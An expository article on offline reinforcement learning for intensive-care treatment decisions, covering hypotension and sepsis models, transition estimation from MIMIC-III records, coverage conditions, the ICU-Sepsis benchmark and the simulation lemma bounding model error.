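# Offline reinforcement learning for safety-critical decisions, and how far learned dynamics models can be trusted

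## Learning a policy from records that cannot be extended

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with repeated decisions, where each choice changes the situation for the next. A program usually learns by acting, observing the result and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it instead learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, from a fixed set of past records produced by other people or programs. Nobody uses the policy until the learning is over. Medicine has become the standard example because hospitals hold many such records and cannot let a half-trained program experiment on patients.

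### One patient, hour by hour

Acute hypotension is blood pressure low enough to threaten life. Intensive-care doctors treat it mainly with fluid through a vein and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, and they must repeatedly decide how much of each to give. *POPCORN* (Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2020) frames these decisions as a learning problem, using 10,142 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records.

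The *state* $s$ is the patient's recorded condition at a given hour: mean arterial pressure, heart rate, urine output, lactate and five other measurements. Futoma and colleagues allow four levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, so the *action* $a$ is one of 20 combinations. An hour later the patient is in a *next state* $s'$, and the *transition probability* $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the chance of each possible next state. The *reward* $r$ is the score for that hour: 1 point if the next mean arterial pressure reaches 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), a common target, fewer points below that, and none under 30. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a point ten hours away is worth about 0.35 of a point now. Together with the distribution $d_0$ of starting states, these make up a Markov decision process, or MDP, written $(\mathcal{S},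 \mathcal{A}, P, d_0, r, \gamma)$.

The Markov assumption and the choice of reward both deserve some suspicion. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, which is a strong assumption for a sick person. Futoma and colleagues avoid it by treating the patient's true condition as hidden and updating the probabilities of five possible conditions, given all earlier measurements and treatments. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, studied the same illness but instead put 29 variables in the state, including past treatments. The reward is also a human choice. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) tried three: one based on blood pressure and urine volume, one on the estimated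 probability of death, and one that counts only whether the patient leaves intensive care alive.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *value* is the sum of discounted rewards that a patient starting in state $s$ can expect under it, up to the last decision $H$:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

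$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same quantity for someone who first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. The two fit together in the Bellman equation. In words: an action is worth this hour's expected reward plus the discounted average worth of the states it may lead to. In symbols:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s'), \qquad V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

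For the best possible policy, the average over next actions becomes a maximum:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')$$

The equation reduces a three-day treatment problem to a one-hour problem solved many times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in an hour the patient will be either at the target pressure or worse than before. Reaching the target scores 1 point for that hour and leaves the patient in a state worth 8 points from then on. Getting worse scores 0.5 and leads to a state worth 4. If fluid brings the patient to target with probability 0.6, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the value of giving fluid is $0.8 + 0.9 \times 6.4 = 6.56$. If a vasopressor does so with probability 0.8, its value is $0.9 + 0.9 \times 7.2 = 7.38$, so the best policy gives the vasopressor.

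### What a fixed batch takes away

Suppose the 0.8 comes from a handful of patients who happened to do well, and the true probability is 0.4. The vasopressor is then worth only 5.74, less than fluid. A program that could act would give the drug, record worse blood pressures than predicted and lower its estimate. An offline learner keeps recommending the vasopressor because it cannot collect new records to correct the estimate.

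In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how much this loss of feedback matters on 31 simulated tasks from robot movement, object handling and simple games. One agent learned by acting. A second, called the Tandem agent, received the same data in the same order but never acted, and otherwise differed only in its random starting weights. A third had the first agent's whole record from the start. The two that never acted generally ended up performing worse. In a small maze, only the acting agent reached the goal. The typical spot on its final path had 650 visits in the record, compared with 54.5 and 37 for the other two, which had wandered to places the data barely covered.

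The Tandem agent's failure is informative because poorer data can't explain it. The agent lacked data about its own mistakes. Chen and colleagues also found that an agent that chose when to collect more data recovered the lost performance with extra interactions equal to 6% of its offline dataset. Collecting that much is easy in a simulator, but for the hypotension records the same proportion would be about 600 additional patients.

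### Offline learning and its neighbours

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sort methods by where the data come from. In online learning, the current policy collects the data used to update it. Off-policy learning can also use data from other policies, typically earlier versions of the one being trained, but each new version still collects more. Offline learning uses a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ produced by a *behaviour policy* $\pi_\beta$. In a hospital, that policy is whatever the clinicians did, and no one has a formula for it. Most off-policy algorithms can run on such a dataset without collecting more data, but many then learn badly.

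Imitation learning also works from a fixed dataset, but it ignores the rewards and copies $\pi_\beta$. Gottesman and colleagues built such a policy for hypotension. It finds the 50 recorded situations most like the present one and recommends the action that clinicians took most often in them. A perfect copy performs only as well as the clinicians did. Offline reinforcement learning is meant to outperform them, so it has to estimate what would have happened under treatments that the patient did not get.

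Even a policy that only copies recorded actions can accumulate errors quickly. Levine and colleagues cite a result for a learner that is given the correct action for every recorded state but still errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on similar states. Over $H$ decisions, the best guarantee on its expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner can also visit new states under its own policy and get the correct action there, the guarantee improves to $H\epsilon$. Futoma and colleagues follow each patient for at most 71 hourly decisions, so at an error rate of 1%, the worst case is about 50 mistakes for the first learner and 0.7 for the second, ignoring constant factors. The first figure is higher because a mistake can lead to an unfamiliar state, where the 1% rate no longer applies and another mistake is more likely.

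In the 2000s, researchers called offline reinforcement learning "batch reinforcement learning", and Levine and colleagues point to 2005 papers by Ernst and colleagues and by Riedmiller. The term was ambiguous because a "batch" can also be one of many portions of data that a program works through while more keep arriving, so a 2012 survey distinguished "pure" from "growing" batch learning. Levine and colleagues chose "offline" to avoid this ambiguity. Their tutorial restated the problem for deep neural networks, which can use far larger datasets but are especially vulnerable when a policy leaves the situations in the data.

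### With or without a model of the patient

A *model-free* method estimates values directly, without estimating how likely any next state is. Fitted Q-iteration, the method of the 2005 papers, computes the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ for each recorded transition using its current estimate of $Q$, fits a new $Q$ to those targets, and repeats. A *model-based* method first estimates the dynamics, $\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)$, and then plans with the estimate, either by solving the Bellman equation or by training a policy on *rollouts*, which are sequences of simulated steps. Some methods combine the two, using a model to supply simulated transitions to an otherwise model-free learner.

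Futoma and colleagues argue for using models in medicine because models generally need less data and the kind they use can handle missing measurements, which are very common in clinical records. A model can also be reused when the goal changes. When Futoma and colleagues replaced the blood-pressure reward with one that penalised high lactate, they could keep the dynamics and plan again. This worked reasonably well for models fitted at least partly to the patient data, but much less well for one tuned only for the value of the original policy. Clinicians can also inspect a model's predictions. They plotted the blood pressures that each model predicted for each of the 20 treatments, and compared forecasts up to 12 hours ahead with the patients' actual measurements. The model tuned only for value predicted pressures far outside the range of the data, an error a doctor would spot at once.

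The best policy for the model may not be the best policy for the patient. Any simple model of human physiology is wrong somewhere, and fitting it as closely as possible to the records does not guarantee that it is right where the decision depends on it. In a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the usual method of fitting a model and then planning with it barely beat choosing treatments at random. POPCORN, which also takes into account how good the resulting policy is when fitting the model, did better, though still well short of the best possible. A variant tuned only for the policy's value treated the simulated patients about as well as POPCORN did. So in that test, the case for an accurate model rests more on people being able to check and reuse it than on better treatment.

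### Why medicine, and what else

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, explains that most work on healthcare is offline because unsafe exploration on patients is unacceptable. A phone app that sends exercise reminders is an exception, since it can vary them at random without much risk. Experimenting with treatments for hypotension is far riskier, but clinicians need guidance because, as Gottesman and colleagues note, there is little high-quality evidence from randomised trials. Clinicians therefore treat hypotension differently, so the records contain alternatives for a learner to compare. These comparisons can mislead the learner whenever the choice of treatment depended on something that nobody recorded.

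Researchers can test the whole process, from collecting records to using the learned policy, without real patients. In *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the dataset comes from simulated patients, the learner trains on it without access to the simulator, and the trained policy then treats the same simulated patients.

Operators of industrial machines face a similar problem, since they have plenty of data but little freedom to experiment. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) learned a combustion simulator from power stations' historical records, trained a control policy on a mixture of real and filtered simulated data, and reported its use in four large coal-fired plants in China. In robotics, *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics* (2026) describes a policy trained entirely inside a fixed dynamics model. Engineers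 can at least test such a policy on the robot after training and see whether it fails.

### Two meanings of "safe"

Papers in this field use "safe" to mean two different things, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

In one sense, a policy is safe if it does nearly as well as the best available action, so that $V^{*}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)$ stays small. The concern is a bad choice based on little evidence, like the vasopressor above. In the other sense, a policy is safe if it never exceeds a limit on harm, however good its results are otherwise. Researchers express such a limit by adding a cost $c$ to the MDP, separate from the reward, which makes it a *constrained* MDP. These limits vary in strictness. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes the common version, in which the expected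 discounted cost must not exceed a limit, $V_c^{\pi}(s) \le \kappa$, and a stricter one, in which every state must satisfy $h(s) \le 0$. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) requires the total cost to be zero.

A policy can earn a high reward without being safe. Under the reward of Futoma and colleagues, an hour with a blood pressure below 30 scores 0 and an hour at target scores 1, so a policy that risks such an hour can make up the lost point with somewhat better pressures later, and may still have the highest expected reward. A safety limit is not enough by itself either, since a policy that never gives vasopressors will respect any limit on their dose while patients die of low blood pressure. Making the penalty for harm very large does not really solve the problem. Zhao advises against expressing hard clinical exclusions only as large negative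 rewards, because an optimiser can still accept the penalty in exchange for reward elsewhere. He also has doubts about limits on expected cost where violations are rare but severe. If each violation has a cost of 1, a limit of 0.01 allows a violation in roughly one of every hundred patients.

Futoma and colleagues partly treat staying close to what clinicians did as a third kind of safety. They forbid any action to which their estimate of the clinicians' policy gives less than 3% probability, and say that this provides a "soft notion" of safety. This keeps the policy where there are data. But Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, point out that an existing policy may be sub-optimal and may itself break the limits, and a faithful copy would inherit both faults. The usual formulation of safe offline learning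 therefore imposes the cost limit and closeness to past behaviour as two separate constraints.

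## Estimating how patients respond from a fixed dataset

Both kinds of safety depend on predicting what each treatment will do, so a model-based method has to estimate the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ from the records. Counting the recorded transitions is enough in a small problem, but in a larger one most combinations of state and treatment have few records or none, so the estimate depends more on the modeller's assumptions.

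### Counting

Let $N(s,a,s')$ be the number of times that patients in state $s$ received treatment $a$ and were next in state $s'$. Let $N(s,a)$ be the total over all next states. The counting estimate is

$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

This is the *maximum-likelihood* estimate, meaning that no other set of probabilities makes the recorded outcomes more probable. A planner can then compute values as though the estimated MDP were the real one, which is usually called "certainty equivalence" (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*).

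In an invented example, patients with low blood pressure either improve or worsen over the next hour. Doctors gave fluids 200 times, and 150 of those patients improved. They gave a vasopressor 4 times, and all 4 patients improved. They never gave a third drug. The estimated chances of improvement are 0.75 for fluids, 1.00 for the vasopressor, and 0/0, which is undefined, for the third drug. A planner that trusted these estimates would give everyone the vasopressor, because its estimated chance of a patient getting worse is zero.

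### Smoothing and the Dirichlet posterior

*Laplace smoothing* removes the undefined case by adding a small number $\delta$ to every count:

$$\hat{P}_{\delta}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s') + \delta}{N(s,a) + \delta\,|\mathcal{S}|}$$

Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of possible next states, which is two in the example. With $\delta = 1$, each treatment gets one imaginary patient who improved and one who worsened. The estimates become 151/202 for fluids, 5/6 for the vasopressor and 1/2 for the third drug.

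Smoothing still gives a single number per treatment, whether it comes from 200 patients or four. A Bayesian estimate reflects the number of patients by giving a distribution over the unknown probabilities. The usual starting point, or prior, is a *Dirichlet* distribution, whose density is proportional to $\prod_{s'} p_{s'}^{\,\delta-1}$. The probability of the recorded outcomes is proportional to $\prod_{s'} p_{s'}^{\,N(s,a,s')}$. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, another Dirichlet distribution with parameters $N(s,a,s') + \delta$. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) starts from this posterior in its work on hypotension and notes that the posterior mean is the smoothed estimate.

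With two outcomes and $\delta = 1$, the prior is uniform, so every probability of improvement between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before seeing the data. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two smoothed counts, the posterior mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\alpha\beta/\left[(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)\right]}$.

| Treatment | Records | Improved | Raw frequency | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
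|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.748 | 0.030 |
| Vasopressor | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.833 | 0.141 |
| Third drug | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.5 | 0.289 |

The vasopressor still has the highest mean, but the posterior probability that fluids are better is 24%. The ranking also depends on the prior. With five imaginary patients per outcome instead of one, the mean falls to 0.643 for the vasopressor but only to 0.738 for fluids, so fluids rank higher. The estimate for the third drug comes entirely from the prior.

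The prior matters much more when there are hundreds of possible next states. In *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, Valdettaro and Faisal (2024) applied this kind of model to the data behind the AI Clinician, a sepsis-treatment system that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. That problem has 752 patient states. With $\delta = 1$, a treatment with 20 real records in some state would also have 752 imaginary ones. Valdettaro and Faisal instead chose $\delta = 0.072$ using a standard statistical criterion. That still adds about 54 imaginary records for every state and treatment, and they found the resulting transitions looked essentially random.

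Their alternative was a sparse prior, which allows only the next states seen in the data, plus death. With this prior, the choice of policy clearly changed the expected outcome. They report that both the policy and its estimated value are sensitive to the prior, and leave open how to choose one. Because the same records can make treatment look almost irrelevant or quite important depending on the prior, a posterior from clinical data means little unless the prior is reported with it.

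### Coverage

Whether a dataset is good enough depends on the policy. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the discounted share of decisions at which a patient treated under policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and receives $a$:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

Let $d^{D}(s,a)$ be the share of the dataset with that state and action. The dataset *supports* $\pi$ if $d^{D}(s,a) > 0$ wherever $d^{\pi}(s,a) > 0$. Support is a yes-or-no condition, and a single record satisfies it. The *concentrability coefficient* measures how thin the data are at the worst point:

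$$C^{\pi} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}$$

Here 0/0 counts as 0, and a positive number divided by 0 counts as infinity. If the example involves only one decision, the coefficient is $204/200 = 1.02$ for always giving fluids, $204/4 = 51$ for always giving the vasopressor, and infinite for always giving the third drug. Dividing the 204 records by these coefficients gives 200, 4 and 0, the number of records in which each policy's treatment was given. For one method of estimating values, Jiang and Xie derive an error bound that grows with $\sqrt{C^{\pi}/n}$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset. By that bound, evaluating the vasopressor policy as accurately as the fluids policy takes 50 times as much data.

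When a policy makes a series of decisions, the coefficient also depends on which states the policy leads to. A policy that uses only familiar treatments can still, after several hours, bring patients into conditions that doctors rarely let develop.

*Full* coverage means that $C^{\pi}$ is finite for every policy, and *partial* coverage means that it is finite for one policy of interest, often the best one. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines both and notes that the coefficient for the best policy is often much smaller than the maximum over all policies. Full coverage is implausible in a hospital, where doctors don't give vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure is already high. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) is therefore more relevant to medicine than the earlier theory. Its guarantee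 for maximum-likelihood models needs coverage only of the comparison policy, whereas earlier guarantees under similarly weak assumptions about the model needed full coverage.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a sharper result by Rashidinejad and colleagues. If the coefficient for the best policy is finite, enough data will produce a policy as close to the best as one likes, and the amount needed grows in proportion to the coefficient. If the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee doing better than the behaviour policy. This second claim is best read as describing the worst case. Suppose doctors had split a large number of patients evenly between fluids and the vasopressor, one of the two worked better, and the untried third drug was better still. The coefficient would be infinite, but giving everyone the better of the two tried treatments would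 still improve on the doctors' policy.

The data can't show how well the third drug works. Suppose it helps every patient in one hospital and none in another, and the hospitals are otherwise identical. Doctors in both follow the same policy and never prescribe it, so any dataset is equally likely to come from either hospital. Given that dataset, an estimator returns the same number $q$ for both. Its error is $1-q$ in the first hospital and $q$ in the second, so the larger error is at least 0.5, however many records of patients given fluids the dataset contains.

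### Assumptions that fill empty cells

Any estimate for an untried treatment therefore depends on an assumption that connects it to treatments with records. Suppose the recorded values are 2 for no treatment, 5 for fluids alone and 4 for a vasopressor alone, and doctors have never given both together. If the two effects are additive, fluids add 3 points and the vasopressor adds 2, so the value of the combination is $2 + 3 + 2 = 7$.

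Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, apply this idea to values. They write $Q(s,a)$ as a sum $\sum_d q_d(s,a_d)$, with one term for each drug $d$. With five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, each state then needs 9 free numbers instead of 25. The sum is exact if three conditions hold:

- The patient's condition divides into parts, each of which changes independently and responds to only one drug.
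- The reward is a sum over those parts.
- The policy sets each dose by looking only at that drug's part.

Nobody has to know what the parts are. The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since Tang and colleagues construct examples where all three fail and the sum is still exact.

Fluids and vasopressors don't quite fit these conditions, because both raise blood pressure. Fluids return more blood to the heart, while common vasopressors make the heart beat more strongly and tighten the vessels. Tang and colleagues show in a small example that if two treatments both help and reinforce each other, the additive estimate gets the values wrong but still picks the best combination. The method is unsuitable for two drugs that each raise blood pressure alone but lower it when combined.

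They tested the assumption in a sepsis simulator with eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. When the data came from random treatment of fewer than 5,000 simulated patients, the additive method did better than an unrestricted learner, which treated every combination as unrelated. With more patients, the unrestricted learner did better, because extra data reduces random error but not the error from the assumption. When the data never included the best treatment, the additive method did better even with large datasets.

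On MIMIC-III records of 19,287 patients, the unrestricted learner almost never recommended more than 500 millilitres of fluid in four hours. Clinicians and the additive learner did so more often. The additive policy therefore looks more sensible, but the evidence that it would save more patients is weak. Its estimated value was 91.6, against 90.3 for the clinicians, on a scale where 100 means that everyone survives 48 hours. The standard error was 2.1, which is larger than the 1.3-point difference.

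An assumption like this changes what counts as coverage. Jiang and Xie show that if the functions a method has to estimate are linear in a set of features $\phi(s,a)$, the data only need to cover the directions those features take. The concentrability coefficient can then give way to

$$\max_{u} \frac{u^{\top}\Sigma_{\pi}u}{u^{\top}\Sigma_{D}u}, \qquad \Sigma_{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[\phi\phi^{\top}], \quad \Sigma_{D} = \mathbb{E}_{d^{D}}[\phi\phi^{\top}]$$

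This ratio can be finite even when the original coefficient is infinite. For the untried combination, let the features be a constant 1, an indicator for fluids and an indicator for the vasopressor. If the records divide equally among the three options doctors did use, the ratio is 9. So 900 records without a single case of the combination are worth about 100 direct records, provided that the effects of the two drugs add. We can't confirm that assumption from the data, because the only direct check is to give both drugs.

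#### Neural networks

Neural dynamics models rely on a vaguer assumption, that similar states and doses lead to similar results. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual design. The network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each variable in the next state. Training maximises the log-likelihood of the recorded next states, which for one variable means minimising

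$$-\log \hat{p}(s' \mid s,a) = \log \sigma + \frac{(s'-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

Suppose the network predicts a blood pressure of 70 mmHg and the patient's is 60. Without its constant term, the loss is 3.61 if $\sigma$ is 5, 2.80 if it is 10 and 3.12 if it is 20. Training therefore penalises both overconfidence and excessive caution, and moves $\sigma$ towards the typical size of the error in similar records.

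Unlike the table, the network always produces an answer. If the third drug has its own on/off input, that input was 0 in every record, so the data had no effect on the weights attached to it. The prediction for the drug then depends on those weights' random starting values. The standard deviation that the network outputs has no more basis than the mean. A common response is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ.

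The usual design also treats the next-state variables as independent of one another, once the present state and action are known. For blood pressure this is plainly wrong. Mean arterial pressure is roughly a third of the systolic pressure plus two thirds of the diastolic, so separate random draws can produce three readings that no patient could have. An *autoregressive* model avoids the problem by predicting the variables in sequence, each one given those before it:

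$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s,a) = \prod_{j} \hat{p}_j\left(s'_j \mid s'_1, \ldots, s'_{j-1}, s, a\right)$$

On D4RL, a standard set of simulated tasks, Benechehab and colleagues got better results from a single autoregressive model than from a group of ordinary ones. But the D4RL robot simulators are deterministic, so all prediction error there comes from limited data or a poorly fitting model. With patients, some of the error comes from real randomness, so the result may not carry over.

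#### Histories and physiology

Some models, like the one that Futoma and colleagues used for hypotension, draw on the patient's whole history. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) train a recurrent network, which updates a 128-number summary of the patient as measurements arrive. The network learns to reconstruct the current 38 measurements and patient characteristics from the summary, and to predict the next ones from the summary and the treatment. This approach assumes that the summary contains everything in the history that matters for the future. It also makes coverage harder to check. With 128 continuous numbers, practically no two patients are ever in the same state, so counting records per state is useless.

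Modellers can also use physiology to predict the effect of doses that nobody gave. Mean arterial pressure is roughly the heart's output multiplied by the resistance of the blood vessels, and a model with that equation built in needs only a few quantities from the records. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) mentions a sepsis system by Nanayakkara and colleagues that combines reinforcement learning with such models of the body. The models' predictions fail if the patient's vessels no longer respond to the drug as the equations assume, which can happen in severe sepsis. Benac and colleagues instead use doctors' choices, assuming that the treatments doctors avoided were probably worse.

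### How preparing the records changes the dynamics

To get the counts $N(s,a,s')$ from a hospital database, researchers must first decide what a state is, how long a step lasts and when a patient's record ends.

Grouping patients into broad states puts more records in each cell but makes the patients in a cell less alike. If the four who received the vasopressor were the mildest cases in the low-pressure group, their perfect record is due to their milder illness rather than the drug. Finer groups would separate mild cases from severe ones but leave more cells empty.

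The length of the time step determines which events the model can represent. Most sepsis studies follow the AI Clinician in using four-hour blocks. If a patient's blood pressure collapses, a doctor starts a vasopressor and the patient recovers, all within one block, the data don't show the order of these events. Sun and Tang pair the measurements in each block with the treatment in the next block, so the treatment cannot have affected the measurements it responds to. They compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and the model's prediction error rose with step length, probably because it had to predict further ahead.

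Missing values create another problem, since nurses may measure blood pressure continuously but lactate is measured only when a doctor orders a test. One simple remedy is to repeat the last known value until a new one arrives. The dynamics model will then learn that lactate stays constant for hours and then jumps. The jumps also coincide with tests, which doctors often order because the patient looks worse.

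Finally, the records end before some patients die. Sun and Tang follow patients for at most 52 hours after the onset of sepsis and count anyone alive at discharge or at the end of the record as a survivor, even someone who dies on the fourth day. Mortality is 5.9% in their 18,377 intensive-care stays and about 23% in the dataset behind ICU-Sepsis, which also comes from MIMIC-III but counts deaths within 90 days. The two groups of patients differ, so the follow-up period doesn't explain the whole gap, but a model fitted to the first dataset will predict far fewer deaths than one fitted to the second. To compare the four step lengths on the same patients, Sun and Tang also had to leave out stays shorter than eight hours, which removes the fastest deaths and the fastest recoveries.

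### ICU-Sepsis as a worked case

Choudhary and colleagues built ICU-Sepsis, a ready-made MDP for testing learning algorithms, almost entirely by counting from the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. They warn against using it to guide treatment.

They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and described the patient in each block by 47 numbers. They grouped these descriptions into discrete states using k-means clustering, which assigns each description to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. They then added one state each for survival, death and the end of the episode, and removed states without enough data, which left 716. The 25 actions combine five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The only reward is 1 for survival, with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), so a policy's value is the probability that a patient survives under that policy.

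That makes $716 \times 25 = 17{,}900$ combinations of state and action, each with 716 transition probabilities to estimate. The recorded stays average 13.27 steps, so there are about 226,000 transitions, or roughly 13 per combination. Doctors mostly use a few treatments in any given state, so many combinations have far fewer.

Choudhary and colleagues handle the rare ones with a threshold. A treatment is *admissible* in a state only if it occurs there more than 20 times by their formula, or at least 20 by their text. For admissible treatments, the transition probability is the raw frequency, without smoothing. An inadmissible treatment gets the average of the admissible ones:

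$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}(s)|} \sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}(s)} \frac{N(s,a',s')}{N(s,a')} \qquad \text{for } a \notin \mathcal{A}(s)$$

where $\mathcal{A}(s)$ is the set of admissible treatments in state $s$. They don't offer this average as a prediction of what the rare treatment would do. An algorithm that selects an inadmissible treatment in effect gets a randomly chosen admissible one. They decided against making such choices fatal because an algorithm's score would then mostly reflect how quickly it learned to avoid them.

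The AI Clinician had used a threshold of 5. Choudhary and colleagues built a second version with that threshold and calculated survival in both:

| Policy | Survival, threshold 20 | Survival, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Estimated clinicians' policy | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Best policy for the model | 0.88 | 0.96 |

In the records, 77% of patients survived. Choudhary and colleagues consider 96% unreasonably high, and suspect that the best policy relied on rare treatments that had succeeded by chance. Its simulated stays also averaged 24.8 steps, nearly twice the recorded length. To test this suspicion, they made randomly chosen treatments inadmissible and recalculated survival. The results varied more from run to run in the version with the lower threshold, as one would expect if its best policy depended on a few such treatments. The 88% is more believable, but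 it is also survival inside the model, and nobody has tested that policy on patients.

The higher threshold makes safety harder to study because it hides the effects of rarely tried treatments. In the three-treatment example, only fluids would be admissible, so a policy that chose the vasopressor or the untried drug would get the results of fluids, with a 0.75 chance of improvement. This is partly why random treatment does as well as the clinicians' policy in ICU-Sepsis, where a learner can recommend a dangerous, almost untried dose without causing any extra simulated deaths.

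## How errors in the model become harmful decisions

In the low-threshold version of ICU-Sepsis, the best policy saved 96% of simulated patients, probably by relying on treatments that had succeeded by chance. Several faults can produce such a high survival rate, and it helps to distinguish them.

*Prediction error* is the gap between the next state the model predicts and the one that follows. It can be harmless, since a model that underestimates survival by ten percentage points for every treatment still ranks the treatments correctly. *Compounding error* is the growth of prediction error during a rollout, where each prediction is the input to the next. *Model exploitation* is an optimiser's tendency to favour actions whose predicted results are good only because the model is wrong. *Value overestimation* means that an estimated value is too high, whatever the cause, and it can occur even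 when the model is perfect.

### From one wrong transition to a wrong value

Suppose a policy $\pi$ runs both in reality, with dynamics $P$, and in the model, with dynamics $\hat{P}$, and the rewards are the same in both. Let $J(\pi)$ and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ be its average values over starting patients in reality and in the model. The *simulation lemma* bounds the difference between the two values. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the lemma to Kearns and Singh (2002). *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) uses an exact version, which takes a few lines to derive.

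Imagine a patient whose first $j$ transitions come from the model and whose later transitions all come from reality. Let $W_j$ be the expected discounted reward. Then $W_0$ is $J(\pi)$, and $W_j$ approaches $\hat{J}(\pi)$ as $j$ grows. $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ in a single transition, the one that follows state $s_j$ and action $a_j$. Everything before it comes from the model in both cases. Everything after it comes from reality, where a next state $s'$ is worth $V^{\pi}(s')$. So

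$$W_{j+1} - W_j = \gamma^{j+1}\, \mathbb{E}\left[G(s_j,a_j)\right], \qquad G(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \left[\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right] V^{\pi}(s')$$

$G$ is the error in the expected value of the next state, and it is positive where the model is too optimistic. Adding up the differences for $j = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ leaves $\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)$ on the left, because all the intermediate terms cancel. The weights on the right, $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \ldots$, sum to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The result is

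$$\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \hat{d}^{\pi}}\left[G(s,a)\right]$$

where $\hat{d}^{\pi}$ is the discounted share of decisions that the policy makes in each state, with each action, *inside the model*.

To get a bound from this, suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1, so that no state is worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose also that the total variation distance between $\hat{P}$ and $P$ is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action. This distance is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving $\varepsilon$ from the worst state to the best changes the expected value by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and therefore

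$$\left|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the bound is 3.8 out of a possible 20. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 99 out of a possible 100, which is almost useless. Errors in the predicted reward matter much less, since an error of 0.01 at every step adds at most 1 point out of 100.

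Some of this looseness comes from the way the bound counts. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it charges for another $\varepsilon$ of misplaced probability at every step, even when the total exceeds all the probability there is. They track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions instead. After $t$ steps at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ of the probability still overlaps, which for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is 37% after 100 steps, where the older count would leave nothing. When the rewards are the same in both, their bound is

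$$\left|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

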